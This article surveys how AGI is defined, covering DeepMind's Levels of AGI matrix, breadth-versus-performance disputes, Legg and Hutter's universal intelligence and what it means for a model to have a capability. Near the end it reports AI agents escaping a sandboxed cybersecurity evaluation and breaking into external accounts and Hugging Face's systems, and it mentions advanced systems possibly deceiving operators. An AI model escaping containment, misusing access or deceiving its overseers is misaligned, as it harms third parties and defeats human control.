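# Performance thresholds, generality and real-world demonstration in the definition of AGI

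## The Levels of AGI framework and the two questions it answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks, unlike a system that does one job, such as playing chess. People disagree about how much such a system must be able to do, how well it must do it, and what would prove that it can. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which grades AI systems instead of sorting them into AGI and everything else.

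Mark Gubrud had already used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that such systems need not imitate the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

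The term came into wider use through a book title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001. Legg described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, but this description doesn't specify the tasks or the people.

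### What the DeepMind researchers proposed

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2025), the conference version of the Levels of AGI proposal, reviews nine existing definitions, from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game to the charter of the AI company OpenAI. Its levels are modelled on the standard ones for self-driving cars, which let engineers and regulators discuss a half-automated car without first agreeing on what a fully automated one is. In the abstract of the first version, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues (2023) hoped to provide a similar "common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress".

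From the nine definitions they drew six principles that, in their view, any definition of AGI should satisfy:

1. Capabilities, not processes: what a system can do counts, and how it does it, or whether it is conscious, does not.
2. Generality and performance: a definition needs both the range of tasks and the quality of the work.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones: a robot body is optional, but the abilities to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help are not.
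4. Potential, not deployment: a demonstration that the system can do the required tasks at the required level is enough.
5. Ecological validity: the test tasks should resemble real tasks that people value, for artistic or social reasons as well as economic ones.
6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint: a definition should have grades.

### Performance, generality and the matrix

In the framework, performance is the depth of a system's capabilities, meaning how it compares with human-level performance on a given task. Most levels express this as a percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system at the 50th percentile writes at least as well as half of them.

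Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target performance threshold, so a system's generality depends on the threshold chosen. If p(t) is a system's percentile on task t, its generality at threshold τ is the set of tasks for which p(t) ≥ τ. Raising τ can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

The framework combines the two measures in a matrix, with performance in the rows and generality in two columns. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills.

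| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Toxicity detectors, Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson; leading language models on some tasks | None yet |
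| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; the name for this cell is artificial superintelligence |

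Level 4 was "Virtuoso" in the original; Morris and colleagues now prefer "Exceptional". They describe the placing of the example systems as approximate.

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks, and it may do better on some. Competent AGI, the category that Morris and colleagues think best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. They leave open how many tasks make up "most", and the choice can change a system's level. Suppose a system scores at the 95th percentile on four tasks out of ten, at the 60th on three and at the 30th on three. It reaches the Competent threshold on seven tasks, so it is a Competent AGI if a bare majority is enough, but still an Emerging one if the rule is nine in ten. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since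 people's abilities are uneven too.

The reference group also changes across the levels. It is an unskilled human at Level 1, skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, and everybody at Level 5. Morris and colleagues do not always use the group they specify. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but that level requires a comparison with people who have the skill, and most people do not draw well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to adjudicate claims about AGI, treats the framework as a structured space for locating systems, with no single threshold, and finds that how percentiles translate into levels needs to be specified further. That seems right, since two careful raters could assign the same system different levels without either of them misreading the table.

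The chatbot ratings describe the systems of September 2023 (although the entry for Gemini cites an announcement from that December), and the 2025 revision left them unchanged. Morris and colleagues judged leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. The mathematics rating is now out of date. In *From AGI to ASI*, another DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list among recent results a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI, many of them in computer-checkable form. They call current models superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" for AGI, by which they mean Competent AGI.

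Genewein and colleagues, however, describe that level as the performance of the median human. The matrix sets it at the median *skilled* adult, and the two differ greatly on tasks such as programming or contract law.

### Benchmarks and harnesses

Grading systems with a matrix like this requires a benchmark, which is a common set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that testers can compare systems with each other or with people. Morris and colleagues describe what the benchmark should contain but do not provide one. It should include linguistic, mathematical, spatial and social tasks, tests of learning, and open-ended or interactive tasks that may need human judges. Because nobody can list everything that a general system might do, they want a "living benchmark" with an agreed way of adding new tasks.

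"Levels of AGI" sets different standards for denying and granting a level. Testers can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. They can grant the level if the system passes a majority of the benchmark, including tasks they have newly added, on the assumption that any failures they missed are too unusual to matter in practice. These standards can conflict, because a system could pass nearly everything and still fail at something most people find easy. This is common in current systems. Researchers call a system's profile jagged when it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that look no harder.

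The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The same model may fail a task when it can only produce text and pass when the harness lets it run code or search the web. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone builds a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testers can at least hold the harness constant. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe one attempt, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard of 2025, which runs AI agents through a common harness on nine benchmarks in fields such as software engineering and customer service.

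A percentile rests on assumptions about the tools available to the people as well as to the machine. Burnell and colleagues want the reference group to have the same tools as the machine. Morris and colleagues suggest that the choice may depend on the task. In their example, the useful comparison for a self-driving car is with a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver.

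### The two questions, and five meanings of "real world"

Two of the principles answer questions on which other definitions of AGI differ. One is whether a general system must also reach a set level of performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, two AI researchers, argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because of their breadth. Principle 2 implies that breadth is not enough, because a system that can attempt everything but is unreliable at most of it stays at Level 1.

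Must the system reach that level in the real world? In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Morris and colleagues think that a definition by economic value implies that somebody must first put the system to use. Principle 4 drops that requirement. But "real world" can mean at least five things, and people who agree about one of them may disagree about the next:

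1. Success in an artificial test. The testers design a task to isolate an ability, such as recalling facts or completing a pattern, and nobody needs the answer for its own sake.
2. Success on a realistic work sample. The system does a piece of work that somebody would value outside the test, and graders judge the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed one such task for AGI: writing a program of 10,000 lines without a bug.
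3. Success in a trial with real users or surroundings. The system meets people or places that the testers do not fully control, for a limited time and under observation. Another of Marcus's tasks, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, is of this kind, though the framework would not require it because it is physical.
4. Deployment. The developer releases the system into ordinary use.
5. Measured economic effect. Figures for output, employment or profit change because people use the system.

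The meanings are ordered from the laboratory outwards, but meeting a later one does not imply meeting the earlier ones. A company can deploy a poor system widely, and a very capable system can have no economic effect because the law forbids its use or its developer never releases it. Some proposals also combine two meanings. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" would give an AI system $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. The test measures success in money, but it could be run as a supervised trial of a system that no customer has ever used.

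Principle 4 excludes only deployment and measured economic effect as conditions for AGI. A record of a system in use may still be good evidence of what it can do. Although the principle's title refers to potential, its text calls for a demonstration that the system performs the required tasks at the required level, so even a well-founded forecast of success is not enough. The framework treats independence from human control separately, on a scale of six autonomy levels from no AI to AI as a fully autonomous agent, so a developer could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone.

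Principle 5, by contrast, requires tasks that resemble real ones people value. By that standard, a high score on artificial puzzles is weak support for a claim of AGI, and work samples and trials are natural sources of evidence. Burnell and colleagues, whose own framework consists of cognitive tests, say that such tests are no substitute for trying a system on the actual workflow before deploying it.

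DALL-E 2 shows how the two principles can lead to different ratings. Morris and colleagues rate it as Expert, but they add that it may be only Competent in practice because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best pictures. Skilled prompt writers were selling their prompts on an online marketplace. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance rather than idealized performance, but their table still gives DALL-E 2 the rating it earns with skilled users.

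## Conceptual arguments: is breadth enough, or must performance reach a set level?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued for breadth alone by comparing language models to early computers. They predicted that people will one day recognise the models of 2023 as the first true AGIs, just as they now recognise ENIAC (1945) as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which gave it a range of uses that its predecessors lacked. On this view, later gains in speed and memory made computers better but not more general.

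Agüera y Arcas and Norvig find five kinds of generality in language models:

- **Topics.** The training text covers anything that people have written about online.
- **Tasks.** The same model summarises, translates, answers questions, tells stories and handles customer support.
- **Modalities.** Many models accept images as well as text, and some accept sound, video or signals from a robot.
- **Languages.** Large models converse in dozens of languages and translate even between pairs for which the training data contain no example translations.
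- **Instructability.** A user can describe a new task in the prompt, with a few worked examples or none, and the model attempts it without further training.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument depends most on instructability. A narrow system, even one that does several jobs, does only the jobs its engineers had in mind, whereas a user can give a language model a task that nobody foresaw. They acknowledge that the 2023 models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but they regard fixing every such flaw as a different project, that of building a superintelligence.

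Agüera y Arcas repeated the claim in September 2026 to the journalist George Musser. According to Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he treats the level of a system's intelligence as a second dimension, independent of its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In his explanation, the models became general because predicting the next word well, the only task they learn, requires picking up grammar and a great deal about the world. He therefore suspects that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to all other tasks. Language is not AGI-complete in people, since patients who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, but he sees no such clean separation between language and other abilities inside a language model.

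If he is right, that would explain why so many abilities arrived together, but it wouldn't show that they reached any particular standard. The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks, because a slow computer still gives the right answer eventually, so its range and speed are separate matters. A language model that gets a sum wrong has failed to do the sum. ENIAC also made errors, but its operators could repair a fault, run the program again and expect a correct result. Asking a 2023 chatbot the same question again gave no assurance of a correct answer.

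Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also require some level of performance. They write that the models "perform competently even on novel tasks", and their argument depends on the word "competently". People could type almost anything to an older chatbot such as Mitsuku, which sometimes fooled human judges by changing the subject and echoing a coherent passage of text. If only the range of acceptable inputs counted, Mitsuku would be general, and so would a program that answered every request with random words. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig exclude Mitsuku because of the quality of its answers, so their disagreement with DeepMind is about how high the required level should be.

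### DeepMind's reply

Morris and colleagues reply that if a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct, its generality is "not yet sufficiently performant". Gary Marcus answered the 2023 essay within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He had already defined AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's.

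This reply is short, and the statement of Principle 2 adds little more than that some existing definitions leave performance out. Morris and colleagues offer better support when they discuss consequences. A broad system that often makes mistakes creates the risk that people will rely on bad work. If a system with the same range does most tasks as well as the top tenth of skilled adults, that risk shrinks, but the risk that employers will replace people with it grows. Anyone who wants the term AGI to help predict a system's effects on jobs or safety therefore needs to know its performance as well as its range.

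Part of the dispute is about wording. Morris and colleagues place the 2023 essay's definition at Level 1 of their scale, which they call "Emerging AGI". Both sides therefore call the chatbots of 2023 some kind of AGI, but they disagree about whether the term should apply without a qualifier such as "Emerging".

Agüera y Arcas and DeepMind also disagree about what generality is. Agüera y Arcas treats range and level as independent, but under DeepMind's definition range depends on level, because only tasks on which a system reaches a target threshold count. Suppose system A performs at the 30th percentile on ten tasks, while system B performs at the 99th percentile on one of them and near the bottom on the other nine. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, A has a range of ten tasks and B has a range of one. If the threshold rises to the 50th percentile, A's range falls to zero and B's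 stays at one, so B counts as more general than A even though it does only one task well.

Someone with Agüera y Arcas's intuitions would find this absurd, because A can obviously do more things. DeepMind's side would not, because if the standard is ordinary skilled work, A can't do any of the ten jobs and B can do one. Plotting the number of tasks on which a system reaches each possible threshold would be more informative. A's curve starts high and drops to zero just above 30, while B's stays at one task almost to the end. Both sides could accept these curves as correct and still disagree about which threshold to use.

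Real systems come close to B. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues judge that it does so better than the world's top scientists. They rate it Level 5, but only as a narrow system, because it performs just this one task. Getting better at predicting protein structures would not bring it any closer to AGI, because Principle 2 requires breadth as well as depth.

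DeepMind's table puts calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", even though a pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic and by performance alone would belong beside AlphaFold. The table's rows are therefore not purely a scale of performance, since Level 0 records what kind of thing a program is. This fits badly with the principle that AGI should be defined by capabilities rather than processes. The anomaly doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because a calculator is too narrow to qualify at any level of performance.

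### Depth without perfection

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, accepted that performance matters but still concluded that AGI has arrived in a 2026 comment for the journal *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for the university, they require both breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains rather than superficial engagement.

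They then reject four requirements they think people wrongly add: perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like way of thinking, and superhuman ability. They argue that we call people generally intelligent even though individuals lack perfection, universal mastery and superhuman ability. Language models confidently state falsehoods, but people also have false memories and biases. The four authors also suspect that companies have distorted the debate by setting standards that suit their profits, such as perfect reliability.

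They propose tiers of evidence instead of a single test. The first tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They judge that leading language models have passed the first two tiers.

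The point about human error is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect reliability, but DeepMind does not. Its percentile thresholds already allow for human mistakes, since a system at the median of skilled adults may err about as often as the median skilled adult. The fact that people err too doesn't show that a system's errors are as rare as theirs on the same task. The second tier has a related weakness, because a gold medal shows how well a system performs at its best, whereas Competent AGI requires a minimum level of performance on most tasks. A system with uneven abilities can excel at some tasks and do poorly at others.

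The comparison with individuals is a more serious problem for DeepMind's position. The skilled adults who set the median for Competent AGI are different people for each task. Somebody who speaks one language, cannot program and has never drafted a contract would lose to the median translator, programmer and lawyer. If the task list contains many specialised trades, no human being meets the standard that is supposed to correspond to ordinary general intelligence. Morris and colleagues allow for uneven human abilities only in the share of tasks required, not in the level of performance. They could reply that a person can *learn* to translate or program, and that their framework also requires the ability to learn. That is a fair answer, but it makes the capacity to improve matter more than the level of performance. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, goes further and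 denies that today's models are general, because he thinks an intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. François Chollet has built tests around a similar idea, that intelligence is efficiency in learning.

### A measure with no threshold

A definition can also reward performance without setting any minimum. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the Levels of AGI paper, and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

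Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- **π** is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is whatever earns reward.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total.
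- **E** is the set of all such environments whose rules a computer can calculate. The rules may involve chance.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ(π)**, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

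In one of their simple games, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will come up heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this form.

The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Under this weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on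 average.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It earns a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, repeats that action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. DeepMind's matrix similarly places Deep Blue in the narrow column.

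A weighted sum of rewards and a minimum performance level can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose there are three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Agent X expects a reward of 0.4 in each, so its score is 0.4 × 7/16 = 0.175. Agent Y expects the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, so its score is 0.25 and it ranks as more intelligent. But if an agent must expect at least 0.3 in most environments, X passes and Y fails. The rankings differ because a sum lets a high reward in one environment make up for failure in others, while a minimum does not. A sum also counts every small improvement, including those that a minimum ignores because they stay below the required level.

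The formula also makes no reference to people. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score very well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

Dropping the threshold creates its own problems. Nobody can compute K exactly, so nobody can compute the score; Legg and Hutter offer a definition, not a practical test. The score is also meant to measure performance in "a wide range of environments", but its weighting makes it depend mostly on a small fraction of them, the simple ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits determine almost all of an agent's score.

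The choice of reference computer causes a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter note that switching to another one changes K by at most a constant, but because K is in the exponent, a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct weights under which the score depends almost entirely on one environment, where the agent's first action brings either full reward for ever or none. AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal under the original weights, then scores near 0 if its first action is the wrong one, while an agent that begins differently scores close to 1. They also prove that for any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, some choice of weights puts its score very close to the maximum. They call the measure "entirely subjective". They admit that these reference computers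 are contrived, but they know of no successful way to pick out a natural one.

A definition without a cut-off still involves an arbitrary choice of weights. DeepMind's percentiles have the advantage of comparing systems with a group of people whom testers can, at least in principle, recruit.

### Degrees of generality and the meaning of "human level"

DeepMind's matrix has only two columns for generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call the matrix a valuable starting point, but object that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general the system is. They propose five levels of generality above zero.

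| Level | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | – |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | – |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | – |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | – |

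Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale accounts for how different the tasks are from each other, which a count of tasks misses. A program that plays fifty board games does more tasks than one that writes letters, solves equations and plans journeys, but few people would call it more general, and it would rank lower on their scale. Morris and colleagues could adopt these gradations without changing their definition of generality, since a range of tasks can already be wider or narrower and the two columns merely simplify it.

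Performance still matters on the finer scale. An agent reaches G.1 when it can "master" a task and G.4 when it can "successfully operate" in most domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no figures for how well an agent must perform to master a task or how often it must succeed, so two assessors with different standards of success could rate the same chatbot differently, one at G.3 and the other at G.4.

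DeepMind does set numerical thresholds, and it bases them on human performance. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that this reference point is not fixed. People differ in ability, culture, schooling and the tools they have, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. He adds that even a representative human would not be general in any formal sense, since people fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines and do well mostly where their surroundings have prepared them. He concludes that an unqualified claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false. To define it, the speaker must specify the family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, the measure of performance, and the resources the system may use.

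Majumdar gives two ways to combine performance on many tasks into one figure, corresponding to the two kinds of definition above. The first is the average over the mix of tasks, in which high scores make up for low ones, as in universal intelligence. The second is the highest score θ that the system reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks, where δ is the share on which it may fall short. Competent AGI has this second form, with the median of skilled adults as the minimum for θ and no value yet for δ.

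The DeepMind definition is less open to the objection than the phrase "human-level" because it names a population for each task, though finding a representative sample of that population and calculating the pass mark is hard. But it leaves open the tasks, their proportions and, in part, the tools. Until somebody specifies these, Majumdar's verdict of "undefined" applies to it too. He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status. For example, if the rule is nine tasks in ten, a system that passes exactly that share loses its level when testers add one task that it fails. Such borderline cases would come up because DeepMind wants a benchmark that keeps growing.

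### Arbitrary lines and useful ones

Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", as there is no reason to think that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give a more technical reason to distrust thresholds, citing work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on tests of arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Small models get every problem wrong, and models beyond a certain size get most of them right, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. The improvement looks gradual when the test includes shorter numbers and gives partial credit for correct digits, so a pass mark can make steady progress look sudden.

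This is a sound warning about any announcement that AGI was reached on a certain date. It also counts against part of the 2023 essay, in which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that language models crossed a threshold no earlier system had crossed, and describe a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general intelligence. If ability is continuous when measured finely, the ability to handle unforeseen tasks probably is too, so their threshold needs as much justification as DeepMind's.

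A conventional threshold can still be useful if it is chosen to answer a particular question. Morris and colleagues expect economic disruption and job losses at the Expert level, where machines can replace people in more and more industries. They think extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system that outperforms its human operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. In a 2025 DeepMind paper on AGI safety, Rohin Shah and colleagues use the Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, as their threshold. A labour economist could reasonably choose a lower level without contradicting them.

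Choosing thresholds by purpose justifies having several of them better than it justifies the exact numbers. The argument does not show that employers start to replace people at the 90th percentile rather than the 70th. Morris and colleagues associate job displacement with Expert AGI, but they match OpenAI's definition, which they read as a threshold of labour replacement, to Exceptional AGI. For some purposes, a level for "most tasks" is also unsuitable. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become very good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous while still far from Competent on most tasks, and a safety team that waited for an AGI threshold would act too late.

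### Whether to keep the label

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to stop using AGI as a guiding goal. People disagree about what AGI means, as they do about privacy and fairness, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard argument over such ideas as healthy. They object when a shared word hides the disagreement, because researchers then appear to have a common goal and never have to defend it.

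Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the ability to be trained for any task, success on data not seen in training, and performance that people find surprising. A system may be general in one of these senses but not another. The researchers use "generality debt" for the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for, and the postponed work grows like a financial debt.

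They also argue that no definition of intelligence is neutral, because choosing what to measure means judging which abilities are worth having. They name universal intelligence as a definition that conceals this judgment. Its weights look purely mathematical, but someone chose to count success in simple environments more than success in complex ones, and to treat all goals as equally good.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding the illusion of consensus in "Levels of AGI" by openly comparing rival definitions and the goals behind them. Their Principle 5 is also explicit about values. The charge of generality debt is harder to answer, because the framework does not specify which tasks a system must pass or what share of them. Whoever settles this will decide whose work counts as cognitive work and how much each part of it matters.

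Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing several specific goals instead of a single grand one. For example, a developer could aim to build a system that drafts contracts as well as the median lawyer, and show whether it had succeeded without mentioning AGI. The matrix is compatible with that advice because its basic entry is one system's percentile on one task. The term "AGI" is useful when a law, contract or safety policy has to apply to systems whose uses nobody can list in advance. Its drafters will need to say which tasks they mean and what standard they require.

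## Conceptual arguments: does a demonstrated capability count before deployment?

If somebody published the full list of tasks and the standard for each, a system that met that standard in a company's laboratory would be an AGI under Principle 4, even if the company never deployed it. Morris and colleagues write that demonstrating the required performance "should be sufficient for declaring the system to be an AGI", and that deployment in the open world should not be part of the definition.

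One argument against requiring deployment is that a system's ability is only one of the things that decide whether anybody uses it. A law may forbid its use, the public may reject it, or its developer may think that releasing it would be unethical or unsafe. If the definition requires deployment, these factors help determine whether a system is an AGI. A system could then become an AGI because a parliament repealed a law, without any change to the system itself.

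Morris and colleagues give labour as an example. A definition could require that a system has replaced a certain share of workers, or only that it could replace them. Showing that it has replaced them requires deploying it, whereas a test could in principle show that it can do their work. Replacement is also poor proof of ability, because employers sometimes replace staff with machines that do the job worse, such as many automated telephone menus.

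Principle 4 also makes some tests safer. Because it doesn't require deployment, testers can look for dangerous abilities such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the system from affecting anything outside. Researchers disagree about whether an AGI benchmark should cover such abilities. Morris and colleagues lean towards including them, since most have good uses as well as bad ones, but acknowledge that a public benchmark of this kind could help malicious developers by giving them something to optimise for.

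Isolation can also fail. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised external accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing a system in a sandbox is still safer than releasing it to the public, but only if the testers have good reason to think the sandbox will hold.

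Press accounts have sometimes made Principle 4 sound more permissive than it is. VentureBeat summarised it as meaning that the potential to perform AGI-level tasks is sufficient, "even if it is not deployable". The principle still requires a system to have demonstrated success at those tasks. "Not deployable" is also ambiguous. A system that is legally barred from use can still qualify, but one that is unusable because it breaks down on realistic tasks has not reached the required performance.

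The same article overstates the performance requirement by saying that AGI systems "excel" at their tasks. The Competent level requires a system to match the median of skilled adults on most tasks, not to excel at any of them.

### What it means to say that a system can do something

Principle 4 depends heavily on the word "can". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin work out what "can" should mean for a machine learning model. They start with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

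Testing Kevin on one vase proves little, because he might guess correctly. He has to succeed reliably over a range of suitable vases. The same goes for models. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. With enough luck, it could produce any answer a language model can, but it is able to do almost nothing.

Kevin might also fail in a dim room, or when something distracts him, and still have the skill. Cognitive scientists call the skill his competence and what he does on a given occasion his performance, a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. The framework uses "performance" differently, to mean how a system compares with people. Harding and Sharadin complain that AI evaluations regularly blur competence and performance, and note that the psychologist Chaz Firestone made a similar point in 2020. A language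 model's results can improve a great deal, without any change to its parameters, when testers add worked examples to the prompt or have it reason step by step.

A system can succeed reliably without having the capability being tested. Kevin may have seen all the test vases before and memorised which are genuine, or he may be sorting them by condition in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the most battered. Harding and Sharadin find the same problem in real models. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, largely by accepting conclusions that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers had built to defeat such shortcuts. GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect problems that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

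Their definition deals with all three problems. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Background conditions are everything around the model during the test, such as the form of the prompt and the rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which does not imply a will. Without this requirement, a tester could put the answer into every prompt and credit the model with the ability when it copied the answer out.

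Testers can check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". A model following an instruction to always output 57 will get 23 + 34 right but 24 + 34 wrong. In a full evaluation, testers give the model many versions of the task under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that fail this check. The model has the capability if the remaining outputs are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions.

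The method has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. In translation, almost any change to the wording is relevant to the task, so testers have almost no irrelevant changes to try. Researchers may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which explanation of an output is best, and may have to examine the model's internal workings.

Discarding non-attempts also makes comparisons between models and people misleading. Suppose a model is given 100 contracts to review, makes a real attempt at 40 and gets 36 right. It succeeds in 90% of its attempts, but the client has only 36 usable reviews. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries in only a narrow range of cases. To rank a model against people by percentile, testers should count all 100 contracts, because a lawyer who ignored 60 of them would get no credit for those.

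The boundary of a model is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its parameters and architecture, so in their view a better harness reveals what the model could already do, whereas Burnell and colleagues count the harness as part of the system. A capability claim is clear under either convention if the speaker says which one they are using.

### What one success and one failure can prove

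One success shows that a task is possible for a system, at least under the test conditions, but one failure is much weaker evidence that the task is impossible, because the testers may have chosen a bad prompt or withheld a tool the system needed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other causes of failure unrelated to ability: a random error in text generation, an ambiguous question, or scoring software that misreads a correct answer.

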